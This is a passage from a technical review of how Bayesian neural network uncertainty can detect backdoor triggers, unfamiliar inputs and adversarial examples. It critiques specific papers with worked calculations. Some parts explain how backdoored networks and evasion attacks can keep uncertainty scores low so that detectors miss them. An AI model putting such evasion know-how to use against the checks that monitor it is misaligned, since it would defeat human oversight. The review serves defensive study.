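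A defender who can screen the training set can remove the flagged images and retrain, which is better than monitoring live inputs. Some poisoned images would remain, about 180 of the 3,900 at the average detection rate on GTSRB. *PSBD* measures only detection, not whether a network trained on the remaining data would still learn the trigger. Monitoring the retrained network could still be a useful second check, but that network would have learned the trigger from far fewer examples, if at all, and its uncertainty on triggered inputs could rise or fall.

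### Do Bayesian networks resist backdoors by nature?

All of this assumes that a Bayesian network learns the trigger. Pan and Mishra claim that such networks naturally resist backdoors because their random weights disturb the response to the trigger and their prior discourages large changes in output after small changes in input.

They tested two standard attacks, and both reached 100% success against ordinary networks when the trigger was strong enough. Against Bayesian networks on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, the attack that poisons the training data reached 42% success and the one that adds a backdoor to a trained model reached 60%. On CIFAR-100, neither exceeded 25%. By contrast, Subedar and colleagues measured success rates of at least 88% for data poisoning on both of their datasets.

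Random weights do not necessarily make predictions on triggered inputs uncertain. They also disturb the features of an ordinary cat image, but training sets their means and standard deviations so that the sampled networks still fit the labels. The poisoned labels count in the same loss as the clean ones, so if the noise made the network miss the trigger on most draws, making the trigger's weights larger or less noisy would improve the ELBO. A heavy penalty can prevent that, but it would also make any rare feature harder to learn.

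Poor fitting is therefore a plausible explanation for the low success rates. Mean-field networks with badly chosen priors or starting values sometimes learn very little (one video classifier reached only 2.9% accuracy), and such networks will not learn a trigger well either. Ruling this out would require the Bayesian networks' accuracy on clean test images from each dataset. Pan and Mishra give a single baseline accuracy of 99.5%, which is far above what a network of their design reaches on CIFAR-100 test images, so it may refer to another dataset or to training images.

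The high success rates are also biased evidence, because Subedar and colleagues started from networks that already had the backdoor. They do prove that a mean-field network can hold a backdoor while classifying clean images accurately, so such networks are not immune in general. Some Bayesian training procedures may still make triggers harder to learn. A defender who hopes for this should plant a known trigger in a copy of the training data and measure how often it works.

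### Fitting the uncertainty model to trusted data

An uncertainty model that is never trained on poisoned data has no basis for certainty about triggers. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) applies this idea to reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. It fits a Gaussian process to the agent's behaviour in a clean environment and flags steps with high variance.

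A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. A kernel k measures the similarity, and it is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance. In the basic version without noise, the remaining uncertainty about the function at a new input x is

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top K^{-1} k_x$$

where k_x holds the similarities between x and the reference points, and K holds the similarities among those points. With one reference point and the common squared-exponential kernel, the variance is 0.01 at a tenth of the kernel's length scale from that point and 0.98 at twice the length scale. The outputs at the reference points do not appear in the formula, so for a fixed kernel the variance depends only on where the inputs lie.

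Guo and Huang apply this to pairs of states and actions:

1. Record 20,000 episodes of play in the clean environment.
2. Train a recurrent network to encode each episode, together with a Gaussian process that predicts the final reward from the encoding.
3. During use, encode the steps seen so far. The encoder expects a whole episode, so fill in the future with the ends of recorded episodes.
4. Compute the variance of the current step for each of these completions and average the middle half of the results.

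On three Atari games with a 3 × 3 patch of random pixels as the trigger, Guo and Huang's detector had an average AUROC of 85.6%. The average was 86.8% when an explicit rule switched the agent to a separate bad policy whenever the patch appeared. STRIP scored 90.0% without this rule but only 48.2% with it. In four two-player games, where the trigger is a sequence of moves by the opponent, Guo and Huang's detector averaged 85.9%.

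Their proof assumes that a triggered step's encoding lies farther from the clean reference points than a clean step's does. It then treats a smaller similarity to every reference point as a guarantee of higher variance, which is false when the reference points are correlated. For example, suppose two reference points have a similarity of 0.9 to each other. A clean step with a similarity of 0.5 to both has a variance of 0.74. A triggered step with similarities of 0.49 and 0.30 is farther from both points, but its variance is only 0.66. (Both variances come from the basic formula and leave out the extra term in their approximate version.) Their experiments still show higher variance on triggered steps, so the flaw is a bigger problem for the proof than for the detector.

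### Why a tiny patch may stay close to clean images

The larger problem for image classifiers is the assumption that triggered images lie far from the training data. Suppose a new handwritten 3 differs from the nearest training image in 50 pixels, each black (0) in one image and white (1) in the other. The Euclidean distance between them is √50, or 7.1. Adding a trigger by turning four black corner pixels white raises it to √54, or 7.3. This would barely raise the variance of a Gaussian process that compares pixels, and many ordinary 3s would have a higher variance than the triggered image.

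Learned features do not necessarily help. Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić (2025), in *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense*, examined features from networks trained without labels. Poisoned images with small triggers and changed labels stayed near the clean images. Images from clean-label attacks, which keep the correct label and alter the picture more heavily, moved away from them. Their filter for distant groups of images therefore catches the clean-label attacks and keeps the small-patch images. (Their variational inference estimates the true labels of the training images, and does not put a distribution over weights.)

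*PSBD* reports a similar result. In a network trained on clean data, predictions on triggered images changed under dropout about as often as those on clean images, as if the trigger were a minor blemish. This casts doubt on Subedar and colleagues' untested proposal to train the Bayesian network on clean held-out data, although dropout sensitivity and mutual information are different scores.

Guo and Huang use a bound on variance to argue that clean steps become nearly certain as the clean data grow, but the bound holds for any input. If many clean states lie so close to a triggered one that the kernel changes by at most 0.01 between them, the bound keeps the triggered state's variance below 4% of its prior value. More clean data would then make the detector more certain about the triggered state.

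Their detector probably succeeds with a small patch because a triggered agent takes bad actions, which lead to unusual states that the detector also receives as input. When they optimised a patch on Breakout to keep the variance low, retrained the agent and refitted the detector, the AUROC was still 83.7%. They attribute this partly to the agent's actions and partly to the patch working only against the original Gaussian process. An image classifier takes no further steps after its prediction, so a detector has only the first wrong output to use.

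That output can still be useful if a trusted network scores the suspicious network's label. Suppose the trusted network gives a triggered 3 a probability of 0.98 for "3" and 0.005 for "4", and the suspicious network predicts "4". If the score is the negative logarithm of the trusted network's probability for the predicted label, it is 5.3 here, compared with 0.02 if the suspicious network had predicted "3". *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) similarly compares the losses that a suspicious model and a weaker outside model give to each training label. Poisoned images with simple triggers formed a separate cluster, but those from clean-label attacks overlapped heavily with clean images because their labels are correct and an outside model tends to give them a low loss.

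Another way to make the distance assumption hold is to measure distance in the suspicious network's own features. Gu and colleagues found neurons that became active only when the trigger was present, and in the poisoned network that *PSBD* examined, the features of a clean image and its triggered copy had little in common when dropout was off. A defender could freeze those features and fit a new mean-field last layer to trusted clean images. Trigger neurons are inactive on clean images, so their outgoing weights would keep the prior's standard deviation. If that were 1, five such neurons with an activation of 2 each would give each logit a standard deviation of 4.5. A hundred ordinary neurons, each with an activation of 1 and a fitted weight standard deviation of 0.05, would alone give it a standard deviation of only 0.5.

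This case favours independent Gaussians because the unfamiliar input uses weights that the data never constrained. That no longer holds if the trigger acts through the same neurons as clean images of the target class. None of these papers tests the idea, which needs only a small trusted set and one extra layer. It also explains how clean reference data can help even when a clean network would ignore the patch.

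### Which direction to watch

The defender has to decide whether high or low uncertainty marks an input as suspicious, because reading the score in the wrong direction turns an AUROC of 96.7% into 3.3%. The right choice depends on what the uncertainty model was trained on and how the trigger works.

| Training data of the uncertainty model | Trigger | Direction to watch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspect | Fixed pattern, one target class, many examples | Low, with enough added noise to break clean predictions |
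| Suspect | Target depends on the object | Neither is reliable |
| Suspect | Few examples, or correctly labelled triggered images mixed in | Could be either |
| Trusted | Large change to the input or to later behaviour | High |
| Trusted | Tiny patch | Disagreement with the suspicious network's label |
| Trusted, with the suspicious network's features | Activates neurons that clean images leave silent | High |

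A defender rarely knows which row applies. Flagging scores at both ends of the clean distribution covers more cases, and flagging 2.5% of clean inputs at each end keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%. The lower threshold is useful only if the clean scores at that end are spread out. With ordinary mutual information, they often cluster near zero, where sampling error determines their order.

A defender can get some evidence of whether a trigger raises or lowers the scores by planting one themselves. The defender adds it to a copy of the training set at a realistic rate, retrains the network and compares the scores of new triggered images with those of clean ones. The result applies only to that trigger and rate, so the test is worth repeating with at least one small patch, one trigger that covers the whole image and one attack whose target depends on the object.

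## Unfamiliar inputs with no attacker

When a classifier receives an unfamiliar image by accident, nobody has trained it to respond to that image in a particular way. Mean-field detectors do much better here than in the backdoor case, where such training is the main obstacle. In Raina's tests on handwritten digits, mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar images with AUROCs of 95% to 97%. But detection still requires the sampled networks to disagree on unfamiliar images, and a proof shows that small mean-field networks sometimes cannot.

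### The gap between two groups of training data

Suppose the training inputs form two well-separated groups. An input halfway between them resembles neither, so its predictive variance should be higher than at the groups themselves. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove a limit on how much higher it can be. Their theorem covers a fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer, one output f, and an independent Gaussian for every weight and bias. Take two inputs p and q, and a point r on the straight line between them. The theorem needs one of two conditions:

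- The line passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than p and q are.
- Only one input variable changes along the line, it changes sign, and its absolute value is smaller at r than at p or q.

In either case,

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)]$$

If the variance is 0.01 at both ends, it cannot exceed 0.02 anywhere in the stretch the theorem covers. The theorem doesn't depend on the prior, the data or the training objective, so changing them cannot raise this limit. Foong and colleagues checked this by training a network of 50 hidden units to match a variance curve with a bump in the middle, instead of training it on the ELBO. The network could not fit the bump.

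A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to see the cause. Keep the hidden layer fixed, so that the output is

$$f(x) = w_1\max(0, x) + w_2\max(0, -x) + b$$

Suppose w₁, w₂ and b have priors with variance 1, and the network is trained on one label at x = 1 and one at x = −1, each with noise of variance 0.01. At x = 1 the output is w₁ + b, so the data fix that sum, but b can still vary if w₁ changes in the opposite direction. The same holds for w₂ at x = −1. At x = 0 the output is b alone, so no weight offsets its variation.

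| Input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x = 1 or −1, the training inputs | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| x = 0, never seen | 0.336 | 0.005 |

The exact posterior gives the unseen input 34 times the variance of the training inputs. The mean-field fit gives the unseen input a third of the training inputs' variance, so a detector would flag both training inputs before the unseen one. This is worse than the earlier two-weight example, where the scores were equal.

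With more hidden units the argument is the same. For a fixed hidden layer and independent output weights, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(w_i)\,h_i(x)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(b)$$

where hᵢ(x) is the output of hidden unit i. Each hᵢ is zero on one side of a boundary and linear on the other, so its square is convex, meaning that it never bulges upwards between two points. A sum of such terms doesn't bulge either. Correlated weights would add covariance terms, which can be negative near the data and so allow a bulge between. Randomness in the hidden layer adds a part that is not convex, and most of the work in the proof goes into showing that this part still obeys the bound.

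Monte Carlo dropout is even more limited. If dropout is not applied to the inputs, the variance of a network with one hidden layer is convex everywhere, so the variance between two points never exceeds the larger of the variances at those points.

The limit matters only if exact inference lacks it, so Foong and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling method that approaches the exact posterior, to fit the same kind of network to two clusters of points in the plane. HMC gave markedly higher variance between the clusters than at them, while MFVI and dropout gave equally confident predictions in both places.

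### Deeper networks

A second hidden layer removes this limitation. Foong and colleagues show that a mean-field ReLU network with two hidden layers and enough units can match any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function arbitrarily closely on any bounded region. In their construction, all the weights before the output are nearly fixed, and the second hidden layer has just two units. The first unit computes the desired mean (shifted to be positive), and its output weight is nearly fixed at 1. The second computes the square root of the desired variance, and its output weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so the product of the unit and its weight has the desired variance at every input.

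This result is only limited support for using such a network as a detector. Whoever builds the network has to supply the variance function, which requires already knowing where uncertainty should be high, and the detector was meant to work that out. Training would have to find a suitable function by itself, and the theorem does not show that maximising the ELBO does so.

Foong and colleagues trained deeper networks on the two clusters. At 300 points along the line through both clusters, they compared the standard deviation of the networks' predictions with that of exact inference in an infinitely wide network. Between the clusters, MFVI's standard deviation was often ten times too small, which makes its variance about a hundred times too small. At the clusters, its standard deviation was somewhat too large. Adding layers did not help, and random clusters in five dimensions gave similar results.

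They also started training from a mean-field network that already had the right uncertainty between the clusters, but maximising the ELBO removed that uncertainty. The optimiser moved from a good solution to one with a higher ELBO, so the problem was not simply a failure to find the good one.

Farquhar reports a milder result. His one-layer network showed little uncertainty between groups of data, but a three-layer one showed significant uncertainty, though less than HMC did. The two sides use different priors and judge success differently. Foong and colleagues compared predictions with those of exact inference. They say the earlier paper by Farquhar and his co-authors relied on classification benchmarks and comparisons between weight distributions. A network can classify well and still have the wrong variance in a region without data. Comparing predictions is more relevant to a detector,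 but Foong and colleagues did so only on small regression problems.

A follow-up experiment used a real dataset of 11,934 measurements of ship engines, with 14 input variables. Each model started with five labelled points and was then given 50 more, one at a time, each the point where its predictive variance was highest. The table gives the final test error, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of about 1.

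| Hidden layers | Exact inference, chosen points | Exact inference, random points | MFVI, chosen points | MFVI, random points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

With exact inference, choosing uncertain points cut the error to about a third. With MFVI, it made a shallow network far worse than choosing at random did, and a four-layer network no better. Farquhar warns that active learning can be a poor test of a posterior, because deliberately chosen training data bias the model for reasons unrelated to inference. But Foong and colleagues also found that the one-layer MFVI network never picked any points from many of the clusters, including all those nearest the origin. Those clusters were unfamiliar to the model, but its variance did not reveal this, so a detector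 relying on that variance would miss them.

The theorem shows that MFVI does not automatically share the good behaviour of exact inference. But it covers only networks with one hidden layer and particular lines in input space, and few images lie between other images in a space of 784 pixels. It therefore does not prove that a convolutional classifier will fail to flag an image of a shoe.

### Exact inference is not always a good detector either

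In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning removed the approximation to test the assumption that exact inference behaves well on unfamiliar inputs. As the layers of a Bayesian network become infinitely wide, with prior variances scaled to match, the network becomes a Gaussian process, whose posterior can be computed exactly for regression. The exact posterior still learns from the data in this limit, although the mean-field fit does not. They found that even with exact inference, the uncertainty need not follow the density of the training data.

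In their thought experiment, a model allows only two functions, g and h, which differ everywhere. A few training points in one small region rule out h. No uncertainty then remains at any input, however far from the data, because g is the only function left. Neural networks allow many more functions, but their architecture and prior also restrict the choice.

A Gaussian process with the squared-exponential kernel has the same prior variance everywhere, and the similarity between two inputs falls with the distance between them. Its posterior variance is therefore roughly a constant minus the data density, which is ideal for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

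ReLU networks lack both properties. Their prior variance grows with the size of the input, and their measure of similarity depends strongly on the angle between two inputs, so distant inputs can count as similar. In the extreme case of a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 10 multiplies the output by 10. If the training data make every sampled network output 1 at some input x, they all output 10 at 10x, so they agree perfectly at a point far from any data.

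Two-dimensional examples support this. On two clusters of points, a ReLU network's uncertainty did not follow the data, while networks with cosine activations or with units that respond only near a centre behaved much like the squared-exponential kernel. HMC on networks of moderate width gave similar results, so the effect does not depend on infinite width. With training points on two concentric rings, ReLU networks also did not show high uncertainty in the empty centre. Foong and colleagues did find raised uncertainty between two clusters using ReLU networks and near-exact inference, so the outcome depends on the arrangement of the data as well as the architecture.

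Uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs also depends on the prior. D'Angelo and Henning fitted the same network with two priors, only one of which shrinks the weight variances as layers get wider. Both fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data was vastly different. Foong and colleagues report that with a prior variance of 1 on every weight, the output of a network with four hidden layers of 50 units has a prior standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin. A defender cannot use test accuracy to choose between such priors.

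A prior that improves predictions can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. D'Angelo and Henning fitted noisy samples of a sine wave with a squared-exponential kernel and with a periodic kernel, which builds in the assumption that the function repeats. The periodic kernel cut the test error from 0.029 to 0.014. It also made the sampled functions agree far outside the range of the data, because they all continued the same wave. Convolutional networks build in a similar assumption, that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. This improves classification, but it also makes the sampled networks more likely to agree on pictures unlike the training set.

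The results on images are better than these warnings suggest. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes on 1,000 images to tell two digits apart, then used the exact standard deviation to detect the other eight digits and pictures of clothes. The table shows averages over five pairs of digits.

| Model | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared-exponential, length scale 1 | 99.4% | 84.9% | 89.3% |
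| Squared-exponential, length scale 5 | 99.5% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Infinitely wide ReLU network | 98.9% | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| Infinitely wide cosine network, large weight variance | 99.0% | 89.5% | 97.3% |

The ReLU network, which looked unsuitable in two dimensions, detected images of clothes better than the kernel with the clear theoretical justification. One reason is that pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity between images. Some unfamiliar images are closer to a training digit than some test digits are, so no length scale separates all the unfamiliar images from all the test digits.

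Brightness may also partly explain the ReLU network's success with clothes. Clothes fill more of the frame than pen strokes do, and the prior variance of a ReLU network grows with the total brightness of the image. The network's AUROC was 11 points lower on the other eight digits, where brightness doesn't help. Tests of a detector on digits and clothes should therefore include total brightness as a baseline, since computing it requires no network.

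D'Angelo and Henning also suggest the reverse test, which is to search for inputs with low uncertainty and check whether they look like training data. In two-dimensional slices through image space, the inputs with the lowest uncertainty under the ReLU network barely looked like digits. A benchmark of four chosen datasets would not reveal this.

### Mean-field networks trained on few images

Raina and Schmah compared mean-field networks with ordinary ones when training data are scarce. They trained a small convolutional network, LeNet-5, on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST digits. The unfamiliar images showed clothes, characters from 50 alphabets (Omniglot), Japanese characters (KMNIST) and printed letters (notMNIST). Each test used 5,000 familiar and 5,000 unfamiliar images, and the Bayesian scores used 500 weight samples.

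They also introduced a new score that extends the nearest-neighbour distance between logit vectors. Write d for that distance and d_c for the same distance within class c. The score is

$$d + \min_c d_c - \text{average of } d_c \text{ over the other classes}$$

A high score is suspicious. A clear digit might be 3 units from its own class and 12 from the others on average, which gives 3 + 3 − 12 = −6. A strange image that is 7 units from the nearest class and 10 from the rest scores 7 + 7 − 10 = 4. The score rises if an image is far from every class or is not clearly closest to one. The Bayesian version uses logits averaged over the weight samples.

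The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four unfamiliar datasets.

| Network and score | 500 digits | 1,000 digits | 5,000 digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, entropy | 46.8% | 73.3% | 79.4% |
| Ordinary, logit distance | 84.9% | 87.0% | 94.0% |
| Bayesian, mutual information | 86.7% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Bayesian, predictive entropy | 85.8% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Bayesian, expected maximum logit | 89.2% | 93.5% | 96.4% |
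| Bayesian, logit distance | 90.4% | 93.8% | 96.4% |

Against the ordinary network's entropy, mutual information looks excellent, with a lead of 17 points at 1,000 digits. Against the same ordinary network's logit distance, the lead is only 3.4 points, and it is below 2 points at the other two sizes. So most of the advantage comes from comparing with a weak score. (The 94.0% is approximate. For printed letters, the AUROC and FPR95 behind it are identical to those of a different score at 1,000 digits, which looks like a copying slip.)

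Averaging over weights helps when both networks use the same score. Logit distance improves by 5.5, 6.8 and 2.4 points at three increasing training set sizes. The Bayesian network's higher accuracy probably explains part of this.

The ordinary network may also have been a weak baseline because it overfitted. With 500 training digits, its entropy had an AUROC of 14.5% on Omniglot, so it was usually more confident about foreign characters than about digits. The AUROC was 85.8% with 1,000 digits and 71.7% with 5,000, which is too erratic to be an effect of training-set size. Raina and Schmah saved the Bayesian network whenever its validation accuracy improved, but they describe no such selection for the ordinary network, which trained for 200 passes on very few images.

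The results differ on colour photographs. Raina and Schmah started a ResNet-18 from weights trained on ImageNet, using MOPED for the Bayesian version and ordinary fine-tuning for the non-Bayesian one, and trained both on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The unfamiliar images were house numbers (SVHN), photographs from a related 100-class dataset (CIFAR-100), scenes (Places365) and textures.

| Network and score | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
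| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, entropy | 90.5% | 33.9% |
| Ordinary, maximum logit | 90.7% | 33.3% |
| Bayesian, mutual information | 68.7% | 50.0% |
| Bayesian, predictive entropy | 91.2% | 32.8% |
| Bayesian, expected maximum logit | 92.6% | 28.0% |

Using 500 forward passes improves detection by 0.7 points with entropy and by 1.9 points with the maximum logit. The ordinary network is already a good detector because of its pretrained weights, which leaves little room for improvement. Even the best score flags 28% of familiar photographs when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. Mutual information, the only score meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty, performs by far the worst.

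### Why mutual information failed on photographs

Raina and Schmah blame the plain Gaussian prior for the failure, but the mixture they used for digits also acted as a single Gaussian, as explained earlier. Raina's other study also casts doubt on their explanation. In that study, mutual information averaged 96.1% on MNIST with a plain Gaussian prior, and 93.0% on CIFAR-10 with the same MOPED prior they blame.

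Mutual information gave low scores to clearly familiar photographs but ranked many of the others above the textures. Catching 95% of the textures means flagging 54.9% of the familiar photographs, so the other 45.1% score below nearly every texture. Comparisons with those low-scoring photographs contribute at least 42.9 points to the AUROC of 56.4%. The higher-scoring familiar photographs therefore contribute at most 13.5 points, which means a texture outscores one of them less than a quarter of the time.

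Weak features could produce this pattern. Noise in a weight reaches the output multiplied by the activation that the weight acts on, so an image that activates the features weakly also produces a smaller spread between sampled networks. Consider a choice between two classes, where the texture's activations are half as strong as those of a familiar photograph:

| Image | Gap between logits, mean ± standard deviation | Mutual information | Predictive entropy |
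| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear photograph of a cat | 10 ± 0.4 | 0.000004 | 0.0005 |
| Photograph that could be a cat or a dog | 1 ± 0.4 | 0.015 | 0.59 |
| Texture | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.66 |

Predictive entropy ranks the texture highest. Mutual information ranks it between the two photographs, because the ambiguous one has both a small gap and strong features. The results agree with this account, since the expected maximum logit had an AUROC of 97.6% on textures, so their logits were lower. The paper doesn't report the spread of the logits for familiar and unfamiliar images, which would settle whether the account is correct.

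If this is right, the failure comes from weight noise that is too small and too uniform. MOPED initialized each weight's standard deviation at 1% of the weight's magnitude. Such noise slightly changes every image's prediction, in proportion to how strongly the image activates the network, and carries very little information about which weights the data left undetermined.

### Logit disagreement and the hundredfold multiplier

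Raina's own study used the full training sets, but held out a fifth for validation, and used a larger network, ResNet-34, for CIFAR-10. It compared mutual information with predictive entropy and with the disagreement score, which measures the spread of the predicted class's logit relative to its mean. The last three columns give the share of unfamiliar images missed at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Familiar and unfamiliar data | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, disagreement | AUROC, predictive entropy | Missed, mutual information | Missed, disagreement | Missed, predictive entropy |
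| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, clothes | 95.8% | 98.1% | 98.8% | 28.6% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| MNIST, Omniglot | 96.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 18.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| MNIST, KMNIST | 97.3% | 97.8% | 97.3% | 15.0% | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| MNIST, notMNIST | 95.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 24.8% | 22.4% | 22.1% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 94.8% | 96.8% | 96.7% | 33.6% | 16.1% | 21.6% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 89.8% | 89.8% | 90.3% | 53.5% | 44.4% | 50.7% |
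| CIFAR-10, Places365 | 93.7% | 95.3% | 94.5% | 41.9% | 25.7% | 36.9% |
| CIFAR-10, textures | 93.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 37.1% |

Mutual information is not the best score in any row. Its AUROCs are only slightly lower, but at a fixed false-alarm rate it misses many more images. Raina observes that the distribution of its scores has a longer tail. A few familiar images with very high scores raise the threshold, so moderately suspicious images fall below it. Ambiguous photographs like the one in the cat-or-dog example would have this effect.

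On photographs, the disagreement score misses fewer images than predictive entropy on all four datasets. On MNIST, predictive entropy does slightly better on three of the four. Both scores in each comparison come from the same Bayesian network. Raina reports no results for an ordinary network, so one cannot tell from the table whether the 500 samples were worth computing.

The CIFAR-10 rows also depend on the factor of 100 by which Raina multiplied the last layer's standard deviations. The scaled distribution no longer approximates the posterior in any ordinary sense. The paper does not explain the choice of 100. If the unfamiliar test images influenced that choice, the AUROCs are optimistic, and a defender without such images could not tune the factor in the same way.

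The multiplier may even have made the disagreement score something an ordinary network could supply. If the standard deviations had stayed near their starting values, scaling made them about as large as the weights, so each feature's contribution to a logit has a spread about as large as the contribution itself. If 50 features of one image each contribute +0.2, the logit is 10 and its spread is 1.4, or 14% of the logit. If 30 features of a second image contribute +0.2 and 20 contribute −0.2, the spread is still 1.4 but the logit is 2, so the spread is 71% of the logit. The second image looks suspicious because its features push the logit in opposite directions, which an ordinary network can measure in a single forward pass by dividing the logit by the square root of the summed squared contributions.

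Training may have moved the standard deviations away from their starting values, and if so they would hold some information from the data. Computing the single-pass ratio on the same images would show how much they add. Another useful test would be to apply the multiplier to the ResNet-18 on which mutual information failed. Raina and Schmah do not mention using it there, and the two networks also differ in size and amount of training data, so the jump from 68.7% to 93.0% has several possible causes.

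### Unfamiliar deepfakes

Kose and colleagues' deepfake tests that left one generator out of training are less artificial, because the unfamiliar inputs belong to a known class but come from a new source. The Bayesian ResNet-18's average mutual information was two to eight times as high on the left-out generator as when the model was trained on all five. The comparison is rough because the average for all five includes real videos, but the direction of the rise is consistent with the detection hypothesis.

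The rise in average mutual information did not match the loss of accuracy, and Face2Face is a more extreme example than the one described earlier. The network classified 91% of Face2Face fakes correctly, but its average mutual information was 0.139, higher than on FaceSwap, whose fakes it mostly misclassified. A threshold between those averages would therefore tend to flag Face2Face fakes and miss FaceSwap fakes. With a motion-based detector, the average rose only from 0.007 to between 0.008 and 0.011, although accuracy fell as low as 52%. The paper gives averages but no AUROCs for this test, so it doesn't show how well a threshold would separate individual videos.

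### Against other ways of measuring uncertainty

Of the methods that need no distribution over weights, distance in logit space has come closest to MFVI on digits, and an ordinary network's entropy or maximum logit has come close on photographs. D'Angelo and Henning similarly describe a wider literature in which Bayesian networks are often only marginally better at detecting unfamiliar inputs than models that don't represent epistemic uncertainty.

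These experiments are less informative about how MFVI compares with other approximate posteriors. Farquhar found that mean-field methods performed about as well on ImageNet as methods that keep some correlations between weights. That is reassuring about predictions on familiar images, but the examples in this section show that a fit can predict well on familiar inputs and still have the wrong spread on unfamiliar ones. Neither of Raina's studies includes an ensemble of separately trained networks or a Laplace approximation, though Raina recommends trying a Laplace approximation in both.

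An ensemble of five separately trained networks would be a strong baseline. It takes five training runs but only five forward passes per image, compared with 500 for the mean-field network. Its members can also differ in all their weights together, whereas the mean-field network varies each weight independently. Averaging over weights improved logit distance by several points in Raina and Schmah's tests, so the useful comparison would test whether averaging the five networks improves it by as much.

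If either method won on a benchmark, we still could not conclude that it is closer to the exact posterior. As D'Angelo and Henning point out, nobody knows how well the exact posterior would do on most of these tasks, so an approximation could score higher by departing from it. A defender can ignore that question and pick whichever score works on held-out unfamiliar data, provided the data resemble the inputs the classifier will receive in use.

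## Inputs altered by an attacker at test time

An attacker usually makes an adversarial example by computing the gradient of the network's loss, which shows how the loss changes with each pixel and so which small changes would increase it most. A one-step attack uses the gradient once, while an iterative attack recomputes it many times. Most of the studies below limit how much each pixel may change, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Early studies found that Bayesian uncertainty rose on adversarial inputs, but much of that evidence disappeared once the attacks worked properly.

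### The first tests

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, attacked four kinds of Bayesian neural network trained on MNIST, including one fitted with Bayes by Backprop. As they strengthened their one-step attack, accuracy fell quickly and three scores rose: predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio, which is the share of sampled networks that disagree with the most common prediction. They concluded that such scores could help detect adversarial examples.

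The attack was designed only to change the predicted label, and the paper gives no detection rates. Random noise raised the scores in much the same way, so the increase may have been a response to image damage in general. In one comparison, the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.5, which is enough to turn any image uniform grey.

In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal moved to photographs of cats and dogs, using Monte Carlo dropout before the last layer of a ResNet and 20 passes per image. The good inputs were ordinary test photographs and noisy copies of them. These are the results with a pixel limit of about 0.02:

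| Attack | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, predictive entropy | Labels changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step | 55.7% | 42.6% | 56.3% |
| Iterative | 72.8% | 7.1% | 90.0% |
| Iterative with momentum | 65.7% | 4.8% | 91.7% |

The network was far more confident about the attacked images than about the good ones, so flagging low entropy instead of high would raise the detector's AUROC from 7.1% to 92.9%. Smith and Gal nevertheless concluded that only mutual information was useful. Every attack they tried changed the label more often with dropout on at test time than with it off, although they describe dropout networks as harder to attack.

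Smith and Gal point out a weakness that applies to any Bayesian network. Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, and an attack that makes the network confident in a wrong label lowers that entropy. With two classes and an average probability of 0.999 for the wrong one, mutual information is at most 0.008. An attacker can therefore keep mutual information low without targeting it directly. Smith and Gal did not claim that dropout alone was a convincing defence, and hoped that better approximations of the posterior would be more effective.

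In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) attacked a Gaussian process classifier, which they used as a smoother stand-in for a Bayesian neural network. They showed that the classifier's confidence and uncertainty could both look normal when its answer was wrong.

### The argument that gradients cancel

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) claimed instead, in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, that the attack itself should fail. Suppose a pixel is black in every training image. The data provide no information about its weight in a linear classifier, so the posterior for that weight stays symmetric around zero. Brightening the pixel raises the output of half the sampled networks and lowers the output of the other half. These changes cancel in the average output, so its gradient with respect to that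 pixel is zero and the attacker can't use it to decide how to change the pixel.

Their general argument has four steps:

1. With unlimited data and a large enough network, every network in the posterior has zero loss everywhere on the data manifold, so its loss has no slope along the manifold.
2. Any remaining slope points off the manifold, where the data do not constrain the network.
3. For each network with such a slope, another network fits the data equally well and has the opposite slope.
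4. Under an uninformative prior the two networks have equal posterior probability, so their slopes cancel.

The last step has a gap, because every network can have an opposite without the posterior giving equal weight to both groups. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) calls the earlier result a conjecture and proves it under narrower conditions. The network must be infinitely wide, the average must use the exact posterior, and the data must lie on a linear subspace.

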